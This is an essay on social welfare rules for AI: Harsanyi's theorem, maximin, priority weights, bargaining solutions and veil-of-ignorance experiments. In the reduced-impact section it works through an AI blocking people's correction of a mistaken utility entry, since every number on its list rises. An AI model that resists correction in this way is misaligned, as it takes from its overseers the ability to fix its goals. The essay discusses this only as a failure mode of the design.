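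Diamond's objection is a good reason to doubt the independence axiom for groups, but it doesn't lead to maximin. Epstein and Segal replaced independence with two conditions that apply when the group is indifferent between two lotteries. The first is weaker than independence. It says that if the group mixes the lotteries with chances of one-third and two-thirds, it doesn't matter which lottery gets the larger chance. The second contradicts independence, because it requires the group to prefer a coin toss between the lotteries to either one whenever its members disagree about which is better. Together with the Pareto and continuity conditions, these imply that the group ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, one such function is the product, which gives Diamond's coin toss a score of ½ × ½ = ¼ and a certain gift to one person a score of 1 × 0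 = 0. Unlike maximin, every function they allow also rises whenever a better-off person gains and nobody loses. Some arguments like Harsanyi's also survive the rejection of expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) proved a related, broadly utilitarian theorem that doesn't require individuals or the group to satisfy any of the expected utility axioms.

### From attitudes to risk to attitudes to inequality

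Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The theorem adds up numbers that describe how people rank lotteries, and these need not be amounts of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities sum to about 4.5, and if one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is about 3.2. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when welfare is equal.

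Giving limited priority to the worse off is a form of prioritarianism, the usual name for Parfit's position between Rawls and Harsanyi. A person's priority depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms, not on whether anyone else is better off. The priority is limited because a large enough benefit to a better-off person can outweigh a small benefit to someone worse off.

So the choice between total welfare and limited priority depends on an attitude to risk, which the theorem doesn't settle. Someone with the square-root utility prefers 5 units of welfare for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing, and a group of such people should dislike inequality to the same degree. To reach total welfare, Harsanyi's defenders must also claim that an even chance of doubling or losing all one's welfare is exactly as good as keeping it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this seems implausible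 at first. They defend it indirectly by arguing that, given impartiality, the premises force everyone to have the same attitude to risk in welfare, and that neutrality is the most natural attitude to single out. But they also call that uniformity incredible, and a reader could as easily take it as a reason to doubt the premises.

Many prioritarians want priority for the worse-off without any such tie to risk, so they have to give up the Pareto premise for lotteries. Suppose Ann can have a utility of 4 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0, and nobody else is affected. The gamble gives her a higher expected utility, 5. A designer who maximizes the expected square root of her utility scores the certain option at 2 and the gamble at about 1.6, and so chooses the certain option even though Ann prefers the gamble.

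### Average utility in language-model training

Harsanyi's theorem has become a standard reason for training language models on average utility. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) cite it in *The Sign Estimator* to justify using average utility. They add that summing individual utilities has been the predominant approach in welfare economics since 1955, and that it agrees with ordinary RLHF when everyone has the same preferences.

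When people's preferences differ, maximizing total utility protects a strongly affected minority more than ordinary training does. In one example, 70 percent of users prefer one answer by 1 point, and the other 30 percent prefer a second answer by 10 points. The first answer's average utility is 2.3 points lower than the second's, but it wins about 51 percent of comparisons, so the usual reward model scores it higher. Raising the minority's loss to 1,000 points would barely change that percentage, because those users already choose the second answer almost every time.

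Their remedy fits the reward model to predict only which answer wins most comparisons, not by how much. If utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, this ranks answers by average utility. In tests with simulated users modeled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But it wouldn't help in the 70–30 example, because the utilities there are not symmetric and an answer that wins 51 percent of comparisons still comes out ahead.

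The appeal to Harsanyi is also weaker than it looks. In a footnote, Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities are defined over outcomes that are certain, while the theorem is about lotteries. Their utilities reflect how consistently a user picks one answer over another. A user may pick consistently because the difference is obvious rather than because it matters, and the theorem doesn't justify adding up utilities of this kind.

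### A family of rules between the sum and maximin

Economists often write the sum, limited priority and maximin as cases of one formula, in which utility stands for welfare and must be positive:

W = Σ u^(1−a) / (1−a)

The parameter a sets the strength of the priority. A small gain to one person counts 2^a times as much as the same gain to someone with twice the utility. At a = 0, the formula is the plain sum of utilities. At a = 1, it would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes by the product of people's utilities, a rule that economists associate with John Nash. As a grows without limit, the worst-off person's term dominates the sum and the ranking approaches maximin.

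Suppose a system can give Ann a utility of 4 and Ben 100, or Ann 5 and Ben 6. The last column gives the utility Ben would need, with Ann at 4, for the outcome to be as good as (5, 6).

| a | Score of (4, 100) | Score of (5, 6) | Better outcome | Ben's break-even utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 11 | (4, 100) | 7 |
| 1 | 5.99 | 3.40 | (4, 100) | 7.5 |
| 2 | −0.260 | −0.367 | (4, 100) | 8.6 |
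| 3 | −0.0313 | −0.0339 | (4, 100) | 13.8 |
| 4 | −0.00521 | −0.00421 | (5, 6) | none |

The ranking switches when a is just under 3.3. At a = 4, it would stay switched even if Ben had a billion instead of 100. Whenever a is above 1, each person's term stays below zero however much they have, so one person's gains can add only a limited amount to the total. Priority in this range is limited only in a weak sense, because some losses to Ann are too large for any gain to Ben to outweigh, though gains to enough other people still could.

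Under Harsanyi's premises, the same parameter describes how people should treat risks to their own welfare. Someone with a = 4 would take a guaranteed welfare level of 5.1 over an even chance of 4 or 100. Few people are that cautious, so anyone who accepts the link between risk and inequality has a reason to choose a lower value.

Even moderate values of a change the result in some of the earlier cases. In the app example, the plain layout had higher average utility than the dense one only if more than a sixth of users relied on software that reads the screen aloud. Under the sum of logarithms, about 7 percent is enough for the plain layout to win. Plan B, which gave Ann nothing, still beats plan C at a = 1 but loses to it at a = 2. In the eleven-person dilemma, by contrast, the manoeuvre that saves about eight more people scores higher until a reaches roughly 26. A designer can therefore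 give the worst-off considerable priority without accepting the option that maximin favours in that dilemma.

The formula's rankings depend on where the utility scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility turns the choice above into (14, 110) against (15, 16), and at a = 4 the unequal outcome now ranks higher. At a = 1 or more, a single person near zero can also outweigh everybody else. A designer therefore has to justify the zero point as well as the value of a.

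### Weights by rank, and a guaranteed floor

The generalized Gini function gives priority according to a person's rank instead of their level of utility. It sorts utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight, with larger weights for lower utilities, and adds the results. Equal weights would give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility would give maximin. For Ann and Ben, (5, 6) beats (4, 100) only if the lower utility gets more than 94 times the weight of the higher one, because moving from (4, 100) to (5, 6) gains Ann 1 and loses Ben 94.

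Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the Gini function for systems that serve several users or groups. They want a rule to satisfy efficiency (the Pareto condition), impartiality (anonymity) and equity, and they reject the sum because it fails equity. Moving a point of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one leaves the sum unchanged but raises the value of the Gini function. They also value being able to set the rule anywhere between the sum and maximin. Their method leaves a trained system unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of its actions while it runs, which is useful when different clients want different weights.

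These reasons support giving some priority to the worse-off, but they don't favor the Gini function over the one-parameter family, which satisfies the same three conditions for any a above 0. They also don't determine how steeply the weights should fall. Siddique and colleagues treat the Gini function as a standard choice and note that their framework would work with others.

The two approaches differ on whether people unaffected by a choice can influence it. Suppose a system weights gains by rank, with weights of 6, 2 and 1 from the worst-off person up, and can raise either Ann from 4 to 5 or Ben from 6 to 8.5. If a third person, Cal, is at 10, Ann's gain counts for 6 and Ben's for 5, so the system helps Ann. If Cal is at 1, Ann and Ben each move up a rank, their gains count for 2 and 2.5, and the system helps Ben. Cal's position determines whom the system helps, even though he gains nothing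 either way. In the one-parameter family, his position would have no influence.

To handle chance, Siddique and colleagues apply the Gini function to each user's expected reward instead of averaging the function over outcomes, and argue that only this ensures fair treatment. This matches Diamond's view of the coin. It suits a system that deals with the same users many times, since their luck will even out. For a one-time decision, it would allow one user to get everything, provided that the other had an equal chance. Under this approach, the best action also depends on what each user has received so far, much as treating Ben fairly required remembering the earlier toss.

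Maximizing total utility subject to a floor is simpler. The system discards every option that leaves anyone below a set level of utility, then picks the remaining option with the highest total. Between (4, 100) and (5, 6), it picks the first if the floor is 4 and the second if the floor is 5. The worse-off get no priority above the floor. The designer also needs a backup rule for cases where no option keeps everyone at or above the floor.

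### The price of a small gain and the price of a grave loss

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. Maximin sets no limit on what others must give up for the worst-off person. Suppose a health system can raise one gravely ill patient's utility from 1 to 1.01, or use the same money to raise a thousand others from 2 to 8. Maximin spends the money on the one patient, and would do so even if there were a billion others. Leximin does the same, because the two options don't tie for the worst-off person. At a = 2, the thousand others have by far the stronger claim, although a gain at 1 still counts four times as much as the same gain at 2.

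Critics of the sum offer the opposite example, in which a policy lowers Ann from 8 to 1 and raises each of many other people, all at 8, by a hundred-thousandth of a point. Maximizing the sum favors the policy once more than 700,000 people gain, though none of them would notice the difference. Limited priority raises this threshold but does not remove the problem. The threshold is 5.6 million people at a = 2 and about 12 trillion at a = 10, far more people than exist. In practice, a high value of a can therefore protect Ann almost as well as maximin does, but it also gives little weight to everyone else's losses, which maximin ignores.

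A floor of 2 would block the policy however many people gained from it. But at 1.01 the gravely ill patient is still below the floor, so the choice depends on the backup rule. If that rule is maximin, the thousand others again get nothing.

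## The case for requiring everyone's agreement

The sum rule can require taking everything from a person who is badly off, and maximin can require taking a great deal from a person who is doing well. Neither rule lets the person who loses refuse. Some writers on AI think that a very powerful system should do only what each affected person could accept. A customer who dislikes one company's chatbot can use another, but nobody could opt out of a system that ran most of the economy.

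### A guarantee measured from shutdown

The earlier Alignment Forum post on reduced-impact AI contains a precise rule of this kind. With every utility function on its list set to 0 at shutdown, the AI chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over i of E(uᵢ | O, π) ]

where uᵢ is the i-th function on the list and O is what the AI already knows. Shutting down is always possible, so the policy with the highest minimum can't give any function less than 0.

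If each function belongs to a different person, this guarantee gives everyone a veto. An action goes ahead only if every listed person can expect to do at least as well as they would with the AI switched off. A plan that hurts somebody can still pass if the winners compensate the losers. The option that left Ann at 4, Ben at 4 and Cal at 8 was outside the acceptable set because Ben started at 5. If Ann can give Ben one of her points, the result is 3, 5 and 8, the same as plan A, which nobody has a reason to refuse.

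The guarantee covers expected utility, so it depends on whose information the AI uses. Suppose a flood will hit either Ann's side of a river or Ben's, and a plan takes 1 point from whoever is flooded and gives the other person 3. An AI that thinks the flood is equally likely to hit either side calculates that each person gains 1 point on average. If Ann knows the flood will hit her side, she expects to lose a point and would refuse. The post therefore requires the AI to have all the information its designers have, and acknowledges that they could hardly write it all down. If the AI served a list of people, it would need to know what each of them knows. It would also need to forecast how each person's life would go after a shutdown, including whether somebody would then build a better AI.

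An AI that only had to avoid harm might do very little, so one variant in the post adds a small multiple ε of some main objective to the lowest utility. If the main objective is total utility, the AI picks plan B from the original four options, which tie at a lowest gain of 0. This weakens the guarantee. The chosen policy must still score at least as well as shutdown, so nobody can lose more than ε times the rise in the main objective. With ε at 0.01, somebody could lose up to 2 points if the main objective rose by 200.

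Commenters on the post raised two worries. One is that the AI might protect a mistaken entry on its list. If people later notice the mistake and set out to build a second AI without it, the first AI could raise the mistaken entry's score by stopping them. According to a reply, the zero point gives some protection, because what happens after shutdown includes people building the second AI. Sabotage would therefore push the functions that the second AI would have served below 0. But this protection works only if those functions are on the first AI's list.

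When the entries belong to people, that condition is harder to meet. Designers who are unsure about a single goal can list several functions, including the right one. But if they give each person one entry and misunderstand Cal, nothing on the list represents what he really wants. Suppose that blocking a correction gives Ann and Ben 1 point each and raises Cal's mistaken entry by 3, while Cal actually loses 5. The AI blocks the correction, since every number on its list goes up. The designers could list several guesses about Cal, but the AI would then have to reject any action that scored worse on even one of them.

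The other worry is that the AI will devote most of its effort to someone whose utility is hard to raise. Suppose the AI has 100 hours, and an hour raises Ann or Ben by 1 point but Cal by only 0.01. To make the lowest gain as high as possible, it spends about 98 hours on Cal and one each on Ann and Ben, and all three gain about 0.98 points. Dividing the time equally would give Ann and Ben about 33 points each and Cal a third of a point. Commenters suggested a "soft" minimum, or a rule that starts close to the sum and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow. Either change would weaken the veto, because gains to some people could outweigh a loss to another. To keep the veto, the designers would have to impose it separately and use the new rule only to choose among actions that everybody could accept.

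### Dividing the gains from agreement

Economists study that choice as a bargaining problem. Several people can choose any agreement from a set, and if they fail to agree, each gets a fixed utility. These fallback utilities are called the disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a formula that selects one agreement, so an AI that knew everyone's utilities could calculate the result without any negotiation.

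The Nash solution selects the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where uᵢ is person i's utility under the agreement and dᵢ is their fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses bᵢ, the most that person i could get under any agreement that leaves nobody below their fallback. It measures each person's gain as a share of their largest possible gain,

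rᵢ = (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ)

and raises everyone's share together until it can go no higher.

Suppose person 1 gets x and person 2 gets 20 − 2x, where x can be anything from 0 to 10, and both get 0 if they disagree. Each point that person 1 gives up gives person 2 two more.

| Rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Shares of largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0%, 100% |
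| Maximin on gains | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 67%, 33% |
| Nash | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50%, 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50%, 50% |

Maximin on gains sets x equal to 20 − 2x, so both people get 6.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead applies maximin to each person's share of their best possible gain. Person 1's share is x/10 and person 2's is 1 − x/10, so the lower share is highest when x is 5.

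The difference matters because the units of people's utilities are partly arbitrary. The guarantee rule sets everyone's zero at shutdown but doesn't fix the size of a point. If we halve all of person 2's numbers, so that they run from 0 to 10, maximin on gains picks x = 5 instead of 6.67, although nothing about either person has changed. Both bargaining solutions still pick 5. Halving one person's gains halves every product in the Nash formula, so the same option still has the largest product, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares don't change. In the 100-hour case, both solutions give Ann, Ben and Cal a third of the time each, so the person who is hard to help no longer gets nearly all of it.

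The two solutions can give different results once an agreement that nobody was going to choose is ruled out. Suppose a law prevents person 2 from ever getting more than 10, so that x must be at least 5. The Nash solution stays at (5, 10), which is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (6.67, 6.67) because person 2's largest possible gain has fallen from 20 to 10.

Bargaining also gives Ann more than a veto does. Plan B met the guarantee because it left her utility unchanged. In a bargain, she could hold out for some of the eight points that Ben and Cal stand to gain. If the AI may choose at random between plans, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a coin toss between plan B and plan C. It gives Ann an even chance of gaining one point and Cal an even chance of gaining four, while Ben's expected gain is slightly more than half of his largest possible gain.

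### Kosoy's proposal

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that a transformative AI should choose the future by calculating a bargain among all its users, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She considers that disagreement point natural if the alternative to an aligned AI is a misaligned one that kills everybody. Every user would then get an outcome no worse than death, and she expects a reasonable solution to do much better. As a lower bound, she imagines the AI building each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants.

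Kosoy prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash because it better protects people whom millions of others would like to see suffer. Suppose an AI must choose between protecting one hated person, who gets 10 while everyone else gets 9, and punishing them, so that they get 1 while everyone else gets 10. The Nash solution multiplies everyone's utilities together, so it protects the person if there are up to 21 others, but with 22 or more, their combined small gains outweigh the person's large loss. Kalai–Smorodinsky protects the person however many others there are, because protection gives everyone at least 90 percent of their best outcome, while punishment gives the hated person only 10 percent. This is what Kosoy means when she describes the solution as essentially maximizing a minimum over all users.

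She adds that this result may not hold when people's maximum payoffs are very unequal. Suppose ten people each want all 10,000 plots of land in a region, and value each plot equally, while an eleventh wants only one plot to live on. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives everyone the same share of their best outcome, about a tenth, so the ten get almost 1,000 plots each and the eleventh gets a tenth of a plot. The Nash solution gives her the whole plot, which takes less than a tenth of a plot from each of the others. Measuring people against their best possible outcome favors those who want the most, which is odd for a rule meant to guarantee everyone a decent life.

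Kosoy later suggested bargaining twice, partly to deal with hostile preferences. In the first round, the AI evaluates each person's utility as though everyone else's experiences had turned out as that person would like. The result replaces death as the disagreement point in a second round, which counts people's full preferences. The second round can therefore improve on what people got in the first but can't take it away. She also expects that the designers may have to filter out some extreme users and guard against people misreporting what they want.

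### What happens without an agreement

The disagreement point can matter as much as the formula. If person 1 in the earlier example would have 4 without an agreement and person 2 would still have 0, both solutions move from (5, 10) to (7, 6). Person 1 gains and person 2 loses only because person 1 now has a better alternative to agreement. If the alternative is a contest for control of the AI that person 1 has an 80 percent chance of winning, their expected utilities are 8 and 4. One of the possible agreements already gives them these utilities, and no other is better for both, so the bargain just reflects each person's chance of winning.

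The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from agreement among self-interested people, restricted which fallbacks could count. He excluded what people would gain by preying on one another and the "threat point", at which everyone harms the others as much as they can, even at a cost to themselves. If person 1's 4 points came from robbing person 2, Gauthier would not let person 1 bargain from them. This makes the result fairer, but it requires deciding who is entitled to what before the bargaining begins, so not all the morality in the system can come from agreement.

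Setting everyone's death as the fallback avoids some of this problem, because a billionaire and a refugee would both be left with nothing. But it also sets a very low minimum. Suppose Ann would have 50 without the AI and the bargain gives her 30. The bargain passes because she is better off than dead, but the guarantee rule would exclude it because she would do better if the AI shut down. Kosoy's choice is reasonable only if the alternative is death. If people could wait and build a safer system later, that prospect should be their fallback.

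### The cost of a floor for everyone

A critic of the proposal objected that guaranteeing everyone a minimum could mean giving up most of the value an AI could achieve. The critic guessed that a world of private utopias would lie about halfway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If extinction scores 1 and the best future scores 10²⁰, the halfway point is 10¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of the best. A utilitarian who cares about the total would find that almost as disappointing as extinction.

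The guess is very rough, but simple bargaining examples show how such a loss could happen. In the two-person example, both bargaining solutions yield a total of 15 points out of a possible 20. When more people compete for one divisible resource and each person's utility is proportional to their share, Kalai–Smorodinsky divides the resource equally. If one of a thousand people would get vastly more utility from it than anyone else, total utility can fall to about a thousandth of its maximum.

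Kosoy replied that she is not a utilitarian and that hardly anyone is. She wants an arrangement that she, the great majority of people and the key stakeholders could accept, that misses as few chances as possible to make everyone better off, and that is obvious enough for people to coordinate on. She considers an arrangement acceptable if it is far better than extinction and nobody has good reason to start a war or an AI race to improve on it. She also argued that a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill existing people and use their atoms for minds capable of more happiness. She would still prefer such an AI to a misaligned one, but would actively oppose a utilitarian project if there were a decent chance of something better by her own standards.

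This is a strong argument about what a project can safely announce as its goal. People who expect an AI to sacrifice them have good reason to stop it, and an agreement removes that reason. It is a weaker argument about which outcome is best. The critic, who was not a committed utilitarian either, thought that something like utilitarianism might turn out to be right after long reflection, and did not want a future that would then look like a huge waste. Kosoy answered that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, the bargain would produce a good world by utilitarian standards. That doesn't help if only a few people ever reach this conclusion. Another participant hoped that people living in private utopias would gradually change their minds, but in Kosoy's mathematical ideal the bargain settles the future permanently. People could revise it later only to the extent that their initial utilities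 already favored allowing revision.

### Norms that people negotiate for each role

All of these proposals need a utility function for every person, and Kosoy's also needs a single AI that acts on all of those functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects both requirements. People often can't rank two very different options, and they form and change their preferences as they go along. The paper proposes aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would serve its user's interests within limits that protect others, and would leave hard personal choices to them instead of trying to optimize the user's life.

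On this view, developers already do something similar in RLHF without describing it that way. The people who compare answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally enjoy. Their choices are evidence about a standard, which may require something other than an equal vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they want a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but copyright holders might deserve a veto, because respecting others includes taking their claims to their work seriously.

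Developers can still use maximin to collect judgments. If most annotators don't notice a kind of insult, weighting all annotators equally will train the model to produce it. Developers could instead choose annotators from the people the insult would hurt or, in a serious disagreement, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The paper separates such procedures from the goals they serve. A developer can use the strongest objection to find out what is harmful without believing that an AI should always maximize the lowest utility.

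Negotiated norms would avoid several of the difficulties with a single calculated bargain. Nobody has to place all the consequences of an action on one scale, and a system only has to follow a limited set of constraints instead of inferring what billions of people want. Citizens can also debate a norm more easily than a reward function. The proposal doesn't depend on a developer willing to build an impartially benevolent AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think no developer with a realistic chance of building one has an incentive to do so. Companies and governments can pursue their own interests as long as they gain more from keeping the norms than from breaking them.

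But the negotiation then has to settle most of what the formulas were meant to settle. Suppose a company can run an AI system that earns it 10 and costs each of five neighbors 3. If the company may run the system unless everyone agrees otherwise, the neighbors have to pay it at least 10 to stop. If it needs their consent, it has to offer them 15 in compensation, which is more than it earns, so it leaves the system off. The system stays off in both cases, but in the first the neighbors have to pay the company. The paper mentions two accounts of a fair agreement. On one, it may be enough that everyone gains relative to a fair starting position, with some conditions of symmetry. The other, which the paper favors, requires giving each person a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. The paper leaves the detailed fairness conditions open, so it doesn't determine what the company owes.

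General norms also postpone some conflicts. People with opposed views can all agree that an assistant should avoid harmful language and then disagree about whether a particular joke is harmful. Somebody then has to decide, either by counting votes or by listening to whoever is hurt most, which is the same choice as the one between the sum rule and maximin.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what should happen if people can't agree. When a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own, and the groups lose only the benefit of cooperating. When the effects on others are serious, disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation. In those cases, the researchers hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also suggest aligning systems with norms that people *would* agree on, which avoids the work of actual negotiation and fills gaps in real agreements.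 But then someone who objects to a system has no real veto, and its designers may tell them they would have accepted it under fairer conditions.

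## Would people choose this rule from a fair starting point?

A designer who appeals to what people would accept under fairer conditions has to specify those conditions. Rawls called his version the original position, where people choose the principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, talents, religion and aims in life. Each wants to do as well as possible, but nobody can tell which principle would favor them, so self-interest can't bias the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they compare principles from a fixed list, must agree unanimously and can never reopen the decision.

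Rawls argued that people choosing from a fair starting point would give priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment a few years earlier and concluded that they would choose the rule with the highest average utility.

### Rawls's three conditions

Someone behind the veil can use maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which means picking the option whose worst possible outcome for them is best. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called this rule and the principle of favoring the worst-off in society "two very different things". But the rule can lead to the principle, because the worst outcome for someone behind the veil is to turn out to be the worst-off person.

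Rawls thought maximin was usually a bad way to choose, but that three conditions could make it rational: the person choosing has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options might leave them in a position they couldn't accept. He later said that the first condition matters much less than the other two.

He believed the original position meets all three. People with religious or moral convictions would not risk their freedom to live by those convictions for a chance of a higher income. This does not make them unusually timid, any more than insuring a home does. Even someone who enjoys gambling has a reason to be careful, because they might be born into a repressive society that never lets them gamble.

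The second condition makes more sense for resources than for utility. In the earlier example, plan B gives Ann, Ben and Cal 2, 9 and 12, and plan C gives them 3, 6 and 8. Suppose these numbers are incomes, and that 2 means destitution, 3 is enough for a decent life, and anything more adds little. A person who didn't know which of the three they would be could sensibly choose plan C. But if the numbers are utilities, they already measure how much each outcome matters to the person. Someone who cared little about rising from 3 to 8 would not have a utility of 8. Rawls's argument is therefore harder to make for an AI system that applies maximin to utility than for a society that applies it to rights and income.

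### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin is irrational as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if you stay and death if you go, so it requires you to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the better job.

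Expected utility gives a more sensible answer. If death has a utility of 0, the New York job 90 and the Chicago job 100, you should fly unless the chance of a crash is above 10 percent.

Rawls could accept all of this, since the example doesn't meet his conditions. Travelers can estimate the risk of a crash from past flights, and the person in the example cares a great deal about the better job. But Harsanyi also argued that maximin gives reasonable results only when it recommends roughly the same thing as expected utility. The income example fits this claim. Suppose an income of 2 is worth 0 to a person, 3 is worth 10, and no income is worth more than 11. Someone with an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cal then expects at least 10 from plan C and at most 7.3 from plan B, so they would choose plan C without using maximin.

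Harsanyi tested the principle with the case of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Under the principle, the doctor would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient would want the doctor to treat the one who could recover. Rawls replied that his principle applies to large institutions, not to a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi answered that a country has to make the same choice when it divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients.

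### What depends on the probabilities

In a society of *n* people, Harsanyi's chooser assumes a 1/*n* chance of being each person, so their expected utility is the society's average utility. With the original utilities, plan B averages 7.67 and plan C averages 5.67, so the chooser picks plan B. They would pick plan C only if they thought their chance of being Ann was above 78 percent, with Ben and Cal equally likely otherwise.

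Rawls objected that equal chances would be a guess based on ignorance. He wanted the people behind the veil to disregard any estimate that no particular fact supports. Harsanyi thought this was impossible. Suppose you are offered one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first implies that you think the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and choosing the second implies that you think the candidate has at most an even chance. In the same way, a person who uses maximin acts as though they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off.

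Harsanyi also suggested interpreting equal chances as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight. This is a better defense because it doesn't require anyone to believe they really had a 1/*n* chance of being somebody else. But it makes the result depend on a moral assumption as well as on rational choice. Someone who thinks the worst-off have a stronger claim will reject that assumption, so the thought experiment can't settle the disagreement.

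Hiding how many people are in each position, as Leben proposed, doesn't justify his rule on Rawls's terms. Even without usable probabilities, Rawls's second condition has to hold, and it fails in the eleven-person crash. Maximin secures a minimum 0.11 chance of survival there, which nobody would find acceptable, and people have a lot to gain above that minimum.

Gustafsson (2018) argued in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the parties would reject Rawls's principle even if they had no idea of their chances of being any particular person. In his example, a society can give Alice and Bob a well-being of 2 each, or let a fair coin decide which of them gets 5 and which gets 1. A rule that averages the lowest outcomes selects the first option, because the lowest well-being is 2 there and always 1 with the coin. But Alice and Bob would each expect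 3 from the coin, so whoever the parties turn out to be, they would expect to do better under a different rule. A cautious person might still prefer a certain 2, but the rule would also select a certain 1.1, which only an extremely cautious person would prefer to the coin.

The argument uses the probability of the coin toss, not the probability of being Alice. Gustafsson reads Rawls as excluding only probabilities of being a particular person, since the veil is meant to hide those.

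Rawls preferred a version of his principle that compares people's expectations, and this version favors the coin toss because each person expects 3. But the society then has to leave the loser at 1 after the toss. The same difficulty arose when two people tossed a coin for one unit of health.

### A guaranteed minimum

Rawls's three conditions make a stronger case for a guaranteed minimum than for maximin. They count against maximizing average utility with no safeguards, which could leave some people without basic liberties or enough to live on. If everyone is guaranteed those things, the third condition fails because the alternatives are no longer intolerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls therefore used other arguments to defend the difference principle against average utility with a guaranteed minimum.

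One of Rawls's arguments against utilitarianism is based on what he called the strains of commitment. The parties have to choose a principle that they could willingly keep to, whatever position they turn out to have. Rawls thought that people who did badly so that the better-off could have even more would resent the arrangement. This may well be true of someone whose basic needs go unmet, but it is less obvious for someone who has a secure minimum and could have had slightly more. In 1995 Rawls acknowledged that a view could also be reasonable if it replaced the difference principle with the aim of greater social well-being and a guaranteed sufficient minimum.

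### Groups choosing how to distribute income

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they took from Rawls: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously, and that they would choose the difference principle.

The participants in these experiments considered four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while keeping everyone above a floor, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes the procedure that Frohlich and Oppenheimer used with 34 groups of five university students. The students first ranked the principles, then saw four income distributions, each with five classes, and learned which distribution matched which principle. The chances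 of landing in the classes were 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 percent.

After a comprehension test and another ranking, each student went through four rounds that affected their pay. In each round, they chose a principle, and a random draw put them in one of the five classes. They did not know the exact chances. Finally, each group discussed the principles and tried to agree on one, without knowing which distributions it would apply to.

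Most groups agreed on a principle, as Rawls predicted, but they didn't choose his, which was to maximize the lowest income. Frohlich and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly preferred to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Researchers later repeated the experiment with Polish students and got the same result. When the students ranked the principles individually, maximizing the average with a guaranteed minimum came first and Rawls's principle came last.

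Other experiments also found little support for strict maximin. In a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, only 13.7 percent of subjects behaved as the difference principle requires. In a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues, 9 percent did. In another experiment, 470 participants at two American sites gave the floor principle an average rank of 1.59 out of four.

These results depend partly on how high the floor is. A group that set the floor at the highest level everyone could reach would in effect be choosing maximin. With a lower floor, the group accepts that some people will have less than they could have had, in exchange for a higher average.

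### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Gabriel had proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI, and he helped test the idea. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that recruited 2,508 people, 2,101 of whom were included in the analysis. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus. Some players had a large advantage because their fields had more trees. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should harvest extra trees for the most disadvantaged players or harvest as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields.

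Participants in the control condition knew which field they had before they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, but participants believed they were human in every study except the fourth, where the researchers told them the truth at the start.

After the round, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their first choice but would lose by repeating it.

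| Study | Participants | Main difference | Odds ratio, helping the worst-off | Odds ratio, repeating a choice that now costs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Other players known to be programs | 4.5 | No significant difference |
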